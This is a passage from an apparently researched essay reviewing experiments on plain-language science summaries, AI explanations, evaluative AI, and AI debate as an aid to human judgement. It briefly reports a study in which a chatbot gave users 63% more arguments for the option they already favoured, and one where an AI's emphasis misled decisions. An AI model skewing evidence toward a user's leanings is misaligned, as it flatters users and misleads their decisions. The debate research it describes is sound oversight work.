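In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) looked for the same effect in animated videos. At the University of Cologne, they turned summaries of four psychology studies into videos of about two minutes each. Each study had a technical version, based on the summary its researchers had written for other scientists, and a simple version, based on their plain-language summary. The 179 participants were students of subjects other than psychology, and each watched either the four simple videos or the four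 technical ones.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Simple videos | Technical videos | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | 0.7 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.6 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.3 |
| I can make a decision without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.2 |

The last difference was small enough to be due to chance. The University of Cologne's *Simplified science communication via videos tempt people to overestimate their ability* states that the simple videos led to better comprehension, but participants only rated how comprehensible the videos were and were not tested on what they had understood.

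In both tables, average confidence stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, even after an easy text or video. Most of these students seem to have known that they were not well equipped to judge the science, though plain language made them somewhat less aware of it.

### What larger studies found

Chemistry World objected that the 2017 study had only 73 participants and a moderate effect, in a field where many results have failed to replicate. Small studies are also likely to overestimate an effect when they find one, because only a large difference can be distinguished from chance in a small sample.

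Later studies support the effect in part. In 2021, Kerwer and colleagues compared plain-language summaries of psychology studies with the studies' scientific abstracts. According to Salzmann and colleagues, people found the plain versions easier to understand and more credible, and felt better able to make decisions without an expert. Other teams have found the effect in technology and educational research, among both students and people who work in education.

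Kerwer and colleagues also found that the plain summaries made people more interested in reading the full study. If clear writing had made readers think they already knew enough, they would be expected to show less interest. In the Cologne experiment, people were about as interested in learning more after the simple videos as after the technical ones.

Two much larger studies give more reason for doubt. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon and asked how much they agreed with it, how certain they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. This conceptual replication, which tested the same idea with new materials, did not find the harmful effects of plain language. Readers did think that authors who avoided jargon had more integrity and goodwill.

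In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues had 1,467 lay readers read four short summaries that varied in how easy and how scientific they were. Readers found the texts more credible when the style was scientific, while easier wording made no significant difference. A plain text can therefore lose credibility if its author removes signs of scientific work, such as references and details of method, along with the jargon.

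The easiness effect probably exists in some settings, but the early experiments may have made it look larger and more general than it is. It could also depend on how difficult the comparison text is. Readers are more aware of their limits when a text is full of abbreviations than when it has a few technical terms, which makes the easy version more convincing by comparison.

### When more confidence is reasonable

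The researchers infer that people were overconfident from the fact that easy wording does not give readers expert knowledge. None of these ratings shows overconfidence, because that would require comparing people's confidence with how often they were right.

This inference is sound for most of what a specialist knows, but it goes too far if it means that readers gain no ability. A parent who can read a fluoride study can at least check the dose, so she has some reason to feel more confident. She would be overconfident only if she also felt more confident about things she still can't judge, such as how well the researchers adjusted for arsenic.

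Salzmann and colleagues cite Markowitz (2024), who found that AI-generated summaries helped people understand science and summarise it more accurately, but also contributed to the easiness effect.

People with a little knowledge may be especially likely to miss that a question is beyond them. Nautilus (2023) describes research in *Nature Human Behaviour* that linked a small amount of scientific knowledge with overconfidence. A reader who knows nothing about epidemiology may assume she cannot judge a fluoride study, while one who has just learned what a control group is might find one in the study and think she has finished evaluating it.

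### Longer explanations

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

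The study measured confidence in the system's answer, whereas the easiness experiments mostly asked people about their confidence in themselves. But either kind of confidence, when misplaced, can stop someone from seeking help. A survey of evidence is nearly always longer than a verdict, so its length alone might reassure readers even if they learn little from it.

The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match how confident the model was in each answer. People's estimates came closer to the model's confidence, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

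Wording that shows how sure a system is of each answer can save a user a lot of checking. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, and 50 of them each have a 90% chance of being right while the other 50 each have a 60% chance. It will make about 5 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. If the system expresses more doubt about the second group, the user can check just those 50 answers and cover about 80% of the mistakes. She couldn't tell which answers to check if they all sounded equally sure.

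This works only if the system's reported uncertainty is well founded. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, it was not, but people still relied on it.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Salzmann and colleagues summarise research on using warnings to reduce the easiness effect. In 2013, Scharrer's team told readers that a claim was controversial. The readers agreed with it less and trusted their own decision less, but were no keener to consult an expert. A 2014 warning that the topic was complex also only partly worked. In a 2019 experiment, easy texts remained more persuasive even when their source was not credible.

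The 2013 result is mildly encouraging for surveys of evidence, because a survey already shows readers that specialists disagree, without a separate warning. But the result also suggests that readers who learn of a disagreement may become less sure of themselves without concluding that they should ask someone who knows more.

In 2022, the team tested labels on texts that contained false but plausible scientific claims. The labels said that independent fact-checkers disputed the text. They made people more sceptical and more inclined to consult an expert, but easy texts still persuaded people more than difficult ones.

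Explaining the bias to participants did not help. About half of those in the Cologne study first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video on the easiness effect, its causes and ways to resist it. They rated their ability to evaluate the studies at 3.26 on average, compared with 3.33 for those who had not seen the video. Salzmann and colleagues note that successful videos about other biases lasted about half an hour or more and often included everyday examples. Few people would watch a video that long before asking a chatbot a question.

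Chatbots usually carry a much shorter warning that they can make mistakes. In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested a disclaimer of this kind with 508 adults, who read a finished conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first learned that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. They rated it slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

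Over half of the participants failed a question checking whether they remembered what they had been told about the sources. Excluding them did not change the result much, so inattention is not the whole explanation. Participants' trust was much more closely related to their existing attitudes towards chatbots than to the disclaimer.

The information about sunscreen was correct, so the experiment does not show that the disclaimer left anyone misinformed. If the disclaimer had worked, it would have made people more doubtful of accurate information. The published ratings were also about the chatbot, and a reader could distrust it while overestimating her own ability to judge what it wrote. General disclaimers don't address that mistake, because they warn about the system's limits but not the reader's.

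### Stated doubt and difficult words

Readers who are told how uncertain the science is may wrongly take this as a reason to distrust the text. *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* reports two studies in which people who saw findings as more tentative also found the text less scientifically credible. A specialist would usually draw the opposite conclusion, since an author who admits the limits of a single study is generally more reliable than one who hides them. An AI system that honestly describes weak evidence may therefore lose some readers to a source that sounds more certain.

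Difficult wording makes people more aware of their limits, but it has serious drawbacks. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made scientific information harder to process and increased resistance to persuasion. Ohio State University reports that participants were also more likely to make statements such as "I'm not well qualified to participate in science discussions" after reading jargon.

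That caution has little to do with whether a claim is true. In the climate experiment, technical wording made students less inclined to accept texts that blamed human activity, as the scientific consensus does, but it did not affect their doubts about the natural explanations. A system that used jargon to keep people humble could turn them away from well-supported claims.

Jargon can also have the opposite effect and hide how little an explanation contains. Horizons' *The Language of Science* describes research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and colleagues in which people overrated poor explanations that contained technical terms. When the researchers asked them follow-up questions or had them explain the matter themselves, the participants realised that they had not understood it and lowered their ratings.

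This remedy suits a chatbot better than a printed article, because a chatbot can ask the questions. It could ask the parent to explain in her own words why studies of high fluoride doses may or may not apply to 0.7 mg/L. If she could not, she would have a specific reason to look for help. But answering takes effort, and someone who wants a quick answer may not reply. The method also tests only whether she can explain the argument, which is easier than judging it.

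### Whether clarity is worth the risk

Chemistry World suggests that a little overconfidence might not matter if popular science makes people more likely to reach the same verdict as experts. It also warns that readers who feel as qualified as experts could further weaken respect for expertise. Whether a single user benefits overall depends on how much better she judges the questions within her reach and how many more questions she fails to recognise as beyond her.

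Suppose clearer writing raises the accuracy of the user with 100 questions from 90% to 96% on the 50 easier ones, giving her three more right answers. If her accuracy on the hard questions stays at 55%, she loses an average of 0.3 right answers for each one she now judges herself instead of deferring, which would be right 85% of the time. She is better off unless clearer writing leads her to attempt more than ten extra hard questions. The easiness experiments don't show which outcome is more likely, because they measured how people felt about consulting an expert, not how often they would have benefited from it.

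Readers usually need the most caution at particular steps in an argument, so a system can write the whole survey plainly and say which steps take training to judge. For fluoride, it could tell the parent that she can compare the doses without training but would need it to draw conclusions about low doses from high ones. A general suggestion to consult an expert would help her less, since one expert may give her only one side of a dispute between specialists. She would do better to ask what evidence would change the minds of specialists who disagree about low doses.

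## Evidence or verdict: experiments that compare the two

Numeracy, time and self-knowledge affect what readers can do with evidence. To test whether readers would do better with a verdict, researchers have given some people a recommendation and others only evidence. Most of these experiments come from research on decision support (software that helps people decide) and use questions with known answers.

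### Bluster and Prudence

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against that option and any alternative you raise, but hardly ever gives an opinion. At a talk where more than 100 people chose between them, only three preferred Bluster.

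Miller argues that most AI decision tools recommend an answer, when they should instead present evidence for and against each option without necessarily recommending one. He calls this approach evaluative AI. In his view, a recommendation makes people fixate on a single answer, and they rarely study the explanation, so they follow wrong recommendations or ignore right ones.

Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. This method depends on intuition that a layperson may not have. Miller also limits the proposal to decisions with medium or high stakes that people make rarely and have time to think about. The parent's choice of whether to filter her tap water would qualify, but most questions people ask a chatbot would not.

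### House prices

The first experiments on evaluative AI used the Brier score, which measures accuracy and confidence together. For a yes-or-no question, it is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a true claim an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gives a false claim the same chance scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25, so being confidently wrong is worse than admitting ignorance.

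Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and construction quality. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was right about six and wrong about six.

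| | Prediction and the evidence for it | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

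People with evidence on every price had the best Brier scores, though by a modest margin of about a third of a standard deviation, and they took no longer than the others. They agreed with far fewer of the AI's mistakes than the group that saw its predictions, and disagreed with only slightly more of its correct answers. Giving each price a one-third chance would have scored about 0.22, better than all three groups. The AI's errors help explain these poor scores, since an AI that is wrong half the time would mislead most people who took it seriously.

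For each fact about a house, the system displayed a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the four-study example. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a reader could add up the weights for each price. The AI predicted the price with the highest total, so anyone who added correctly would have arrived at the hidden prediction, even when it was wrong.

Participants did better than that because they also used their own judgement. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Some gave more weight to a house's age or location than to its fireplaces, and others noticed when two prices had similar support. One wrote that "Both medium or low could be viable". But for one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the correct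 answer was high. A reader who has only the system's evidence is unlikely to catch a mistake in it.

### Incomes and word puzzles

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used a different task and got a less encouraging result. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four real individuals, such as their age and whether they had a degree. Participants estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income, and they earned a bonus of up to £6, depending on their accuracy. The AI was a simple statistical model that was correct for 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool.

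Kornowicz compared five conditions. In the condition closest to Miller's proposal, people had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

| What participants received | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| The AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
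| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that any condition was better than another. It was large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect, but could have missed one as small as the one Le and colleagues found. The difference in time was clearer. People who received evidence took about 15 seconds longer per case than those who received only the AI's probability, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

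When people had to ask for the evidence, 57 out of 91 (63%) opened both sides every time, and the rest skipped some of it. This is much more often than people click links in ordinary searches, but these participants were paid for accuracy and needed only two clicks. In a pretest, Kornowicz found that people did not understand bar charts of the evidence well, so he added a written description.

Miller has since tested the idea on another task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed sets of 16 words to 290 people in the UK and asked them whether a particular theme was present. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds, against 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

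The groups did differ in the kinds of mistakes they made. Suppose one person spots 60 out of 100 real themes and wrongly accepts 10 out of 100 false ones, so she is right 75% of the time. Someone who spots 90 real themes and accepts 40 false ones is also right 75% of the time, but needs less evidence to accept a theme. Benk and Miller found that all three groups given recommendations accepted themes on less evidence than the unaided group. The group given only evidence did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

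Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because it does not show up in accuracy figures. People without help were very cautious about saying that a theme was present, so recommendations brought them closer to an even balance between missing real themes and reporting false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the recommendations shifted their standard of evidence just as much.

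### What people remember afterwards

A survey could also teach the user something she can use later. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this by asking participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. For each fact about nutrition, participants answered one question before receiving help, one with help, and one afterwards. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right, though participants were told only that it was right most of the time.

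The researchers measured how much each person closed the gap between their first score and a perfect score. Someone who went from 60% to 80% closed half the gap and scored 0.5. The researchers ran a separate experiment for each form of help, and in each one they also measured how much people learned without AI help, when they were told only whether their answers were right.

| Form of help | Improvement with help | Learning afterwards | Learning without AI help |
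|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three forms improved people's choices while they had help, but only an explanation alone helped them learn more than they did without the AI. That explanation might be "Avocados are a significant source of fat", leaving people to work out which meal contained more fat. Gajos and Mamykina think this extra step made people process the information. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result.

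Explanations alone did well here but badly for house prices, where people who saw evidence for a hidden prediction had the worst Brier score. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily people could connect the explanation with an answer. Someone who knows that avocados are fatty can look for the avocado. People given an unlabelled set of weights for a house had no such obvious next step, and many ignored the weights.

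A survey of scientific evidence can resemble either case. If the parent learns that most of the worrying fluoride studies involved high doses, she can compare those doses with her own water, and she may remember to do the same when she sees another alarming headline. A list of effect sizes from seven studies helps her much less. The nutrition experiment also measured learning only within a session that typically lasted about six minutes. People who enjoy hard thinking learned more from explanations alone than people who don't. Because the simulated AI was always right, the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

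### When the AI is better than the person

Far more experiments have studied people who receive an AI's answer and then decide for themselves. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

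Whether combining people with an AI improved performance depended on which did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one study, the AI recognised fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In the same study, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

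Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. A layperson asking about a technical subject is usually more like the people judging hotel reviews. The meta-analysis therefore supports accepting a verdict from a system known to be more accurate than the user. In most of these experiments the AI gave an answer of its own, so the meta-analysis doesn't compare verdicts with surveys of the evidence. Whether the AI also explained its answer made no significant difference.

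### Two AI systems argue about COVID-19

Experiments on AI debate come closer to disputed science. Researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise more knowledgeable AI systems, so they usually compare it with a single adviser that may be wrong. Like a survey of evidence, a debate sets out the arguments on both sides and leaves the conclusion to the reader.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Fact-checkers had decided which claims were true by comparing them with journal articles.

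Participants gave a first answer and then used one of two forms of help, both running on GPT-4o. In a debate, one AI argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In the other form, a single AI adviser argued for the side the researchers had assigned it, which was the correct side about half the time. Both forms had three rounds, and in both the AIs cited sources and participants could ask questions. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average.

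Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after 448 sessions with a single adviser. Participants with mainstream beliefs benefited most from debate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. For sceptical participants, debate's advantage of 4.7 percentage points could have been due to chance.

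Debate also left people with more appropriate confidence, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for a single adviser (lower is better). Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the average for people who heard only one side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. One pair was about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

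The rise after a debate was statistically significant, but the starting score was worse than guessing. The final score was 57.6%, and a group of about 90 people who were all guessing would do at least that well roughly one time in eleven. The result is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it leaves people well informed. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Of everyone who read a debate, including people who went on to discuss it with others, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident.

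Carro and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier work. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. When the debaters lacked that advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own. A user who asks about fluoride is in a situation similar to the first, because the system has access to studies she hasn't read.

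### How reliable a verdict has to be

An adviser that is right half the time is useful for testing supervision, but few people would keep consulting it. To compare debate with more reliable verdicts, one can split the sessions by whether Rahman's adviser argued for the correct side. The calculations that follow are based on the published figures and are not results the researchers report.

The adviser was correct in 218 sessions, and participants ended up right in 183 of them, or 84%. It was wrong in 230 sessions, and participants ended up right in 86, or 37%. If *r* is the share of verdicts that are correct, and people react to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, the share of users who end up right is

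0.84 × *r* + 0.37 × (1 − *r*).

This equals debate's 70.1% when *r* is about 70%, which is the break-even reliability here.

| How often the adviser is right | Users right after hearing the adviser | Users right if they accept every verdict | Users right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 82% | 95% | 70% |

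With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, users would be right about 79% of the time. That is nine points better than after a debate, but 11 points worse than if they had accepted all its answers. They would catch some of its mistakes but reject many more correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when the AI was better than the person.

The calculation assumes that people's reactions stay fixed, but users who learned that an adviser was usually right would probably accept more of what it told them. This would change the second column but hardly affect the break-even point, because users who accept every verdict also break even with debate at about 70%.

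A more doubtful assumption is that an assigned advocate can stand in for a system that gives its sincere view. Rahman's adviser had to defend its side even when the evidence was against it. A sincere system that was mistaken might express some doubt, which might help users catch more of its errors. Verdicts would then become the better choice at a lower reliability. But the researchers assigned wrong advice across all kinds of claims, while a real system's mistakes probably cluster where the evidence is misleading, which may make them harder for users to catch. The comparison also assumes that debates stay equally helpful as AI systems improve.

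The estimate is imprecise even if all of these assumptions hold. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 58% to 83% if every session is treated as independent, and the true range is wider because each participant took part in several sessions. The break-even point also depends on the user, and is about 74% for participants with mainstream beliefs and 63% for sceptical ones.

A similar calculation is possible for the house-price experiment. When the AI was right, 82.2% of answers in the recommendation group agreed with it, compared with 75.6% in the group with evidence on all three prices. When it was wrong, 26.1% and 46.7% of answers differed from it. Differing from a wrong prediction was not always enough, because two other prices remained and only one was correct. If everyone who departed from a wrong prediction chose the correct price, the two groups would make equally many correct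 choices when

0.066 × *r* = 0.206 × (1 − *r*),

or when the AI is right about 76% of the time. If only half of them did, the figure would fall to about 61%. The break-even reliability is therefore at most about 76%, provided that people in both groups were equally good at finding the correct price once they had departed from a wrong prediction. If the evidence also helped people choose between the other two prices, it could be higher. The calculation also leaves out confidence, which the Brier score counts.

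These figures help reconcile the experiments. Le and colleagues tested an AI that was right 50% of the time, well below the break-even point, and found that evidence was better. Kornowicz's model was right about 75% of the time, and Benk and Miller's AI 70%. If people reacted to these two systems as they did to the house-price AI, recommendations and evidence should have led to nearly the same number of correct answers. Neither experiment found a significant difference in accuracy. The tasks differed, though, so this is only one possible explanation for the mixed results.

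The hypothetical reader in the earlier example had a much higher break-even reliability, 91%, because she overturned only 5% of correct verdicts. Participants in these experiments were less careful. People with evidence on all three house prices disagreed with 24.4% of the AI's correct predictions, and nearly 30% of answers were wrong after Rahman's debates.

### From house prices to disputed science

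A house-price task resembles a scientific dispute in that the reader has to combine conflicting pieces of evidence. But most adults know something about houses, which helped participants decide which evidence to ignore. Few know how to adjust a fluoride study for arsenic, so lay readers would probably correct fewer of an AI's mistakes on such a question. That would make surveys less useful compared with equally reliable verdicts.

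The researchers also fixed the evidence in advance. Every participant in the income experiment saw the same 20 kinds of facts, and the researchers had used a statistical method to calculate how much each one moved the model's estimate. If a survey of fluoride research left readers to guess these weights, it would be harder to use than the evidence in the house-price or income experiments.

Rahman's COVID-19 claims are a closer match because they concern real research on which the public disagrees. But fact-checkers could label each claim true or false, so one AI in every debate was defending the wrong side. In an honest survey of the evidence on fluoride at 0.7 mg/L, all the statements on both sides could be true, and the reader would have to judge how much they prove. The debates were not designed to test that. An 11-minute question-and-answer session also gives people more help than a few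 paragraphs skimmed on a phone.

Chatbots may present less balanced evidence than the systems in these experiments. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed decisions with a chatbot. Across 30 tasks, the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the option a user was already leaning towards than against it. A user who asks such a chatbot for both sides may get an answer that is more one-sided than a survey but less so than the single adviser that misled Rahman's participants.

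Emphasis can also influence readers. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis of a decision. However, all but one of the models also did some harm, for instance when people changed their answer because the analysis drew their attention to a possible bad outcome. A survey of fluoride research that opened with the largest reported loss of IQ could affect a parent in the same way, even if every figure in it were correct.

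A break-even figure is hard to use, mainly because nobody knows how reliable a system's verdicts are on unsettled questions, such as fluoride at 0.7 mg/L. The parent could look at the system's record on questions that were once disputed but are now settled. That record might overstate its reliability, because the system may have learned the answers from texts written after the dispute ended.

### Giving a verdict and the evidence together

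An AI system could do both by stating a conclusion and then setting out the evidence on each side, which might combine the accuracy of a good verdict with a chance to catch mistakes. The experiments support this combination less than one might expect.

In the income experiment, people who received both the AI's probability and the evidence had a Brier score of 0.201 (lower is better), compared with 0.173 for the probability alone and 0.185 for the evidence alone. These differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the combination was better, and it took people the longest. In the word puzzles, adding an explanation to a recommendation did not significantly improve accuracy either, and the people who received both lowered their standard of evidence the most.

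The recommendation group in the house-price experiment also saw a verdict with evidence, but the evidence concerned only the price the AI had predicted. So people learned why that price might be right, but little about why another might be. This is closer to Bluster than to a verdict followed by a survey. It also resembles the explanations for Theta's answers, which made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

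Earlier results are mixed. Kornowicz cites one study in which people did best with both a recommendation and an explanation, and another in which adding recommendations to explanations brought no further benefit. The difference may depend partly on whether people can use the evidence to spot a mistake. In the maze experiments, participants could see when a suggested route went through a wall. An explanation that only restates the AI's reasons gives people no comparable way to spot an error.

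The order of evidence and verdict might matter too. Miller's concern about fixation suggests that people should see the evidence first, or decide for themselves before seeing a verdict. Gajos and Mamykina tried the second approach with nutrition questions. It improved people's final choices, but they learned no more than people who had no help from the AI. Once the recommendation appeared, they may have accepted or rejected it without studying the explanation. Asking for a first answer also takes time, and someone with no idea about fluoride could only guess.

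A system could also give the evidence every time but add a verdict only when it is likely to be right. Kornowicz describes a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues that tried something like this, always showing participants an explanation but showing a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be correct. Participants thought more independently and followed fewer of the AI's mistakes. A chatbot could do the same only if it could identify which of its own answers were likely to be wrong.
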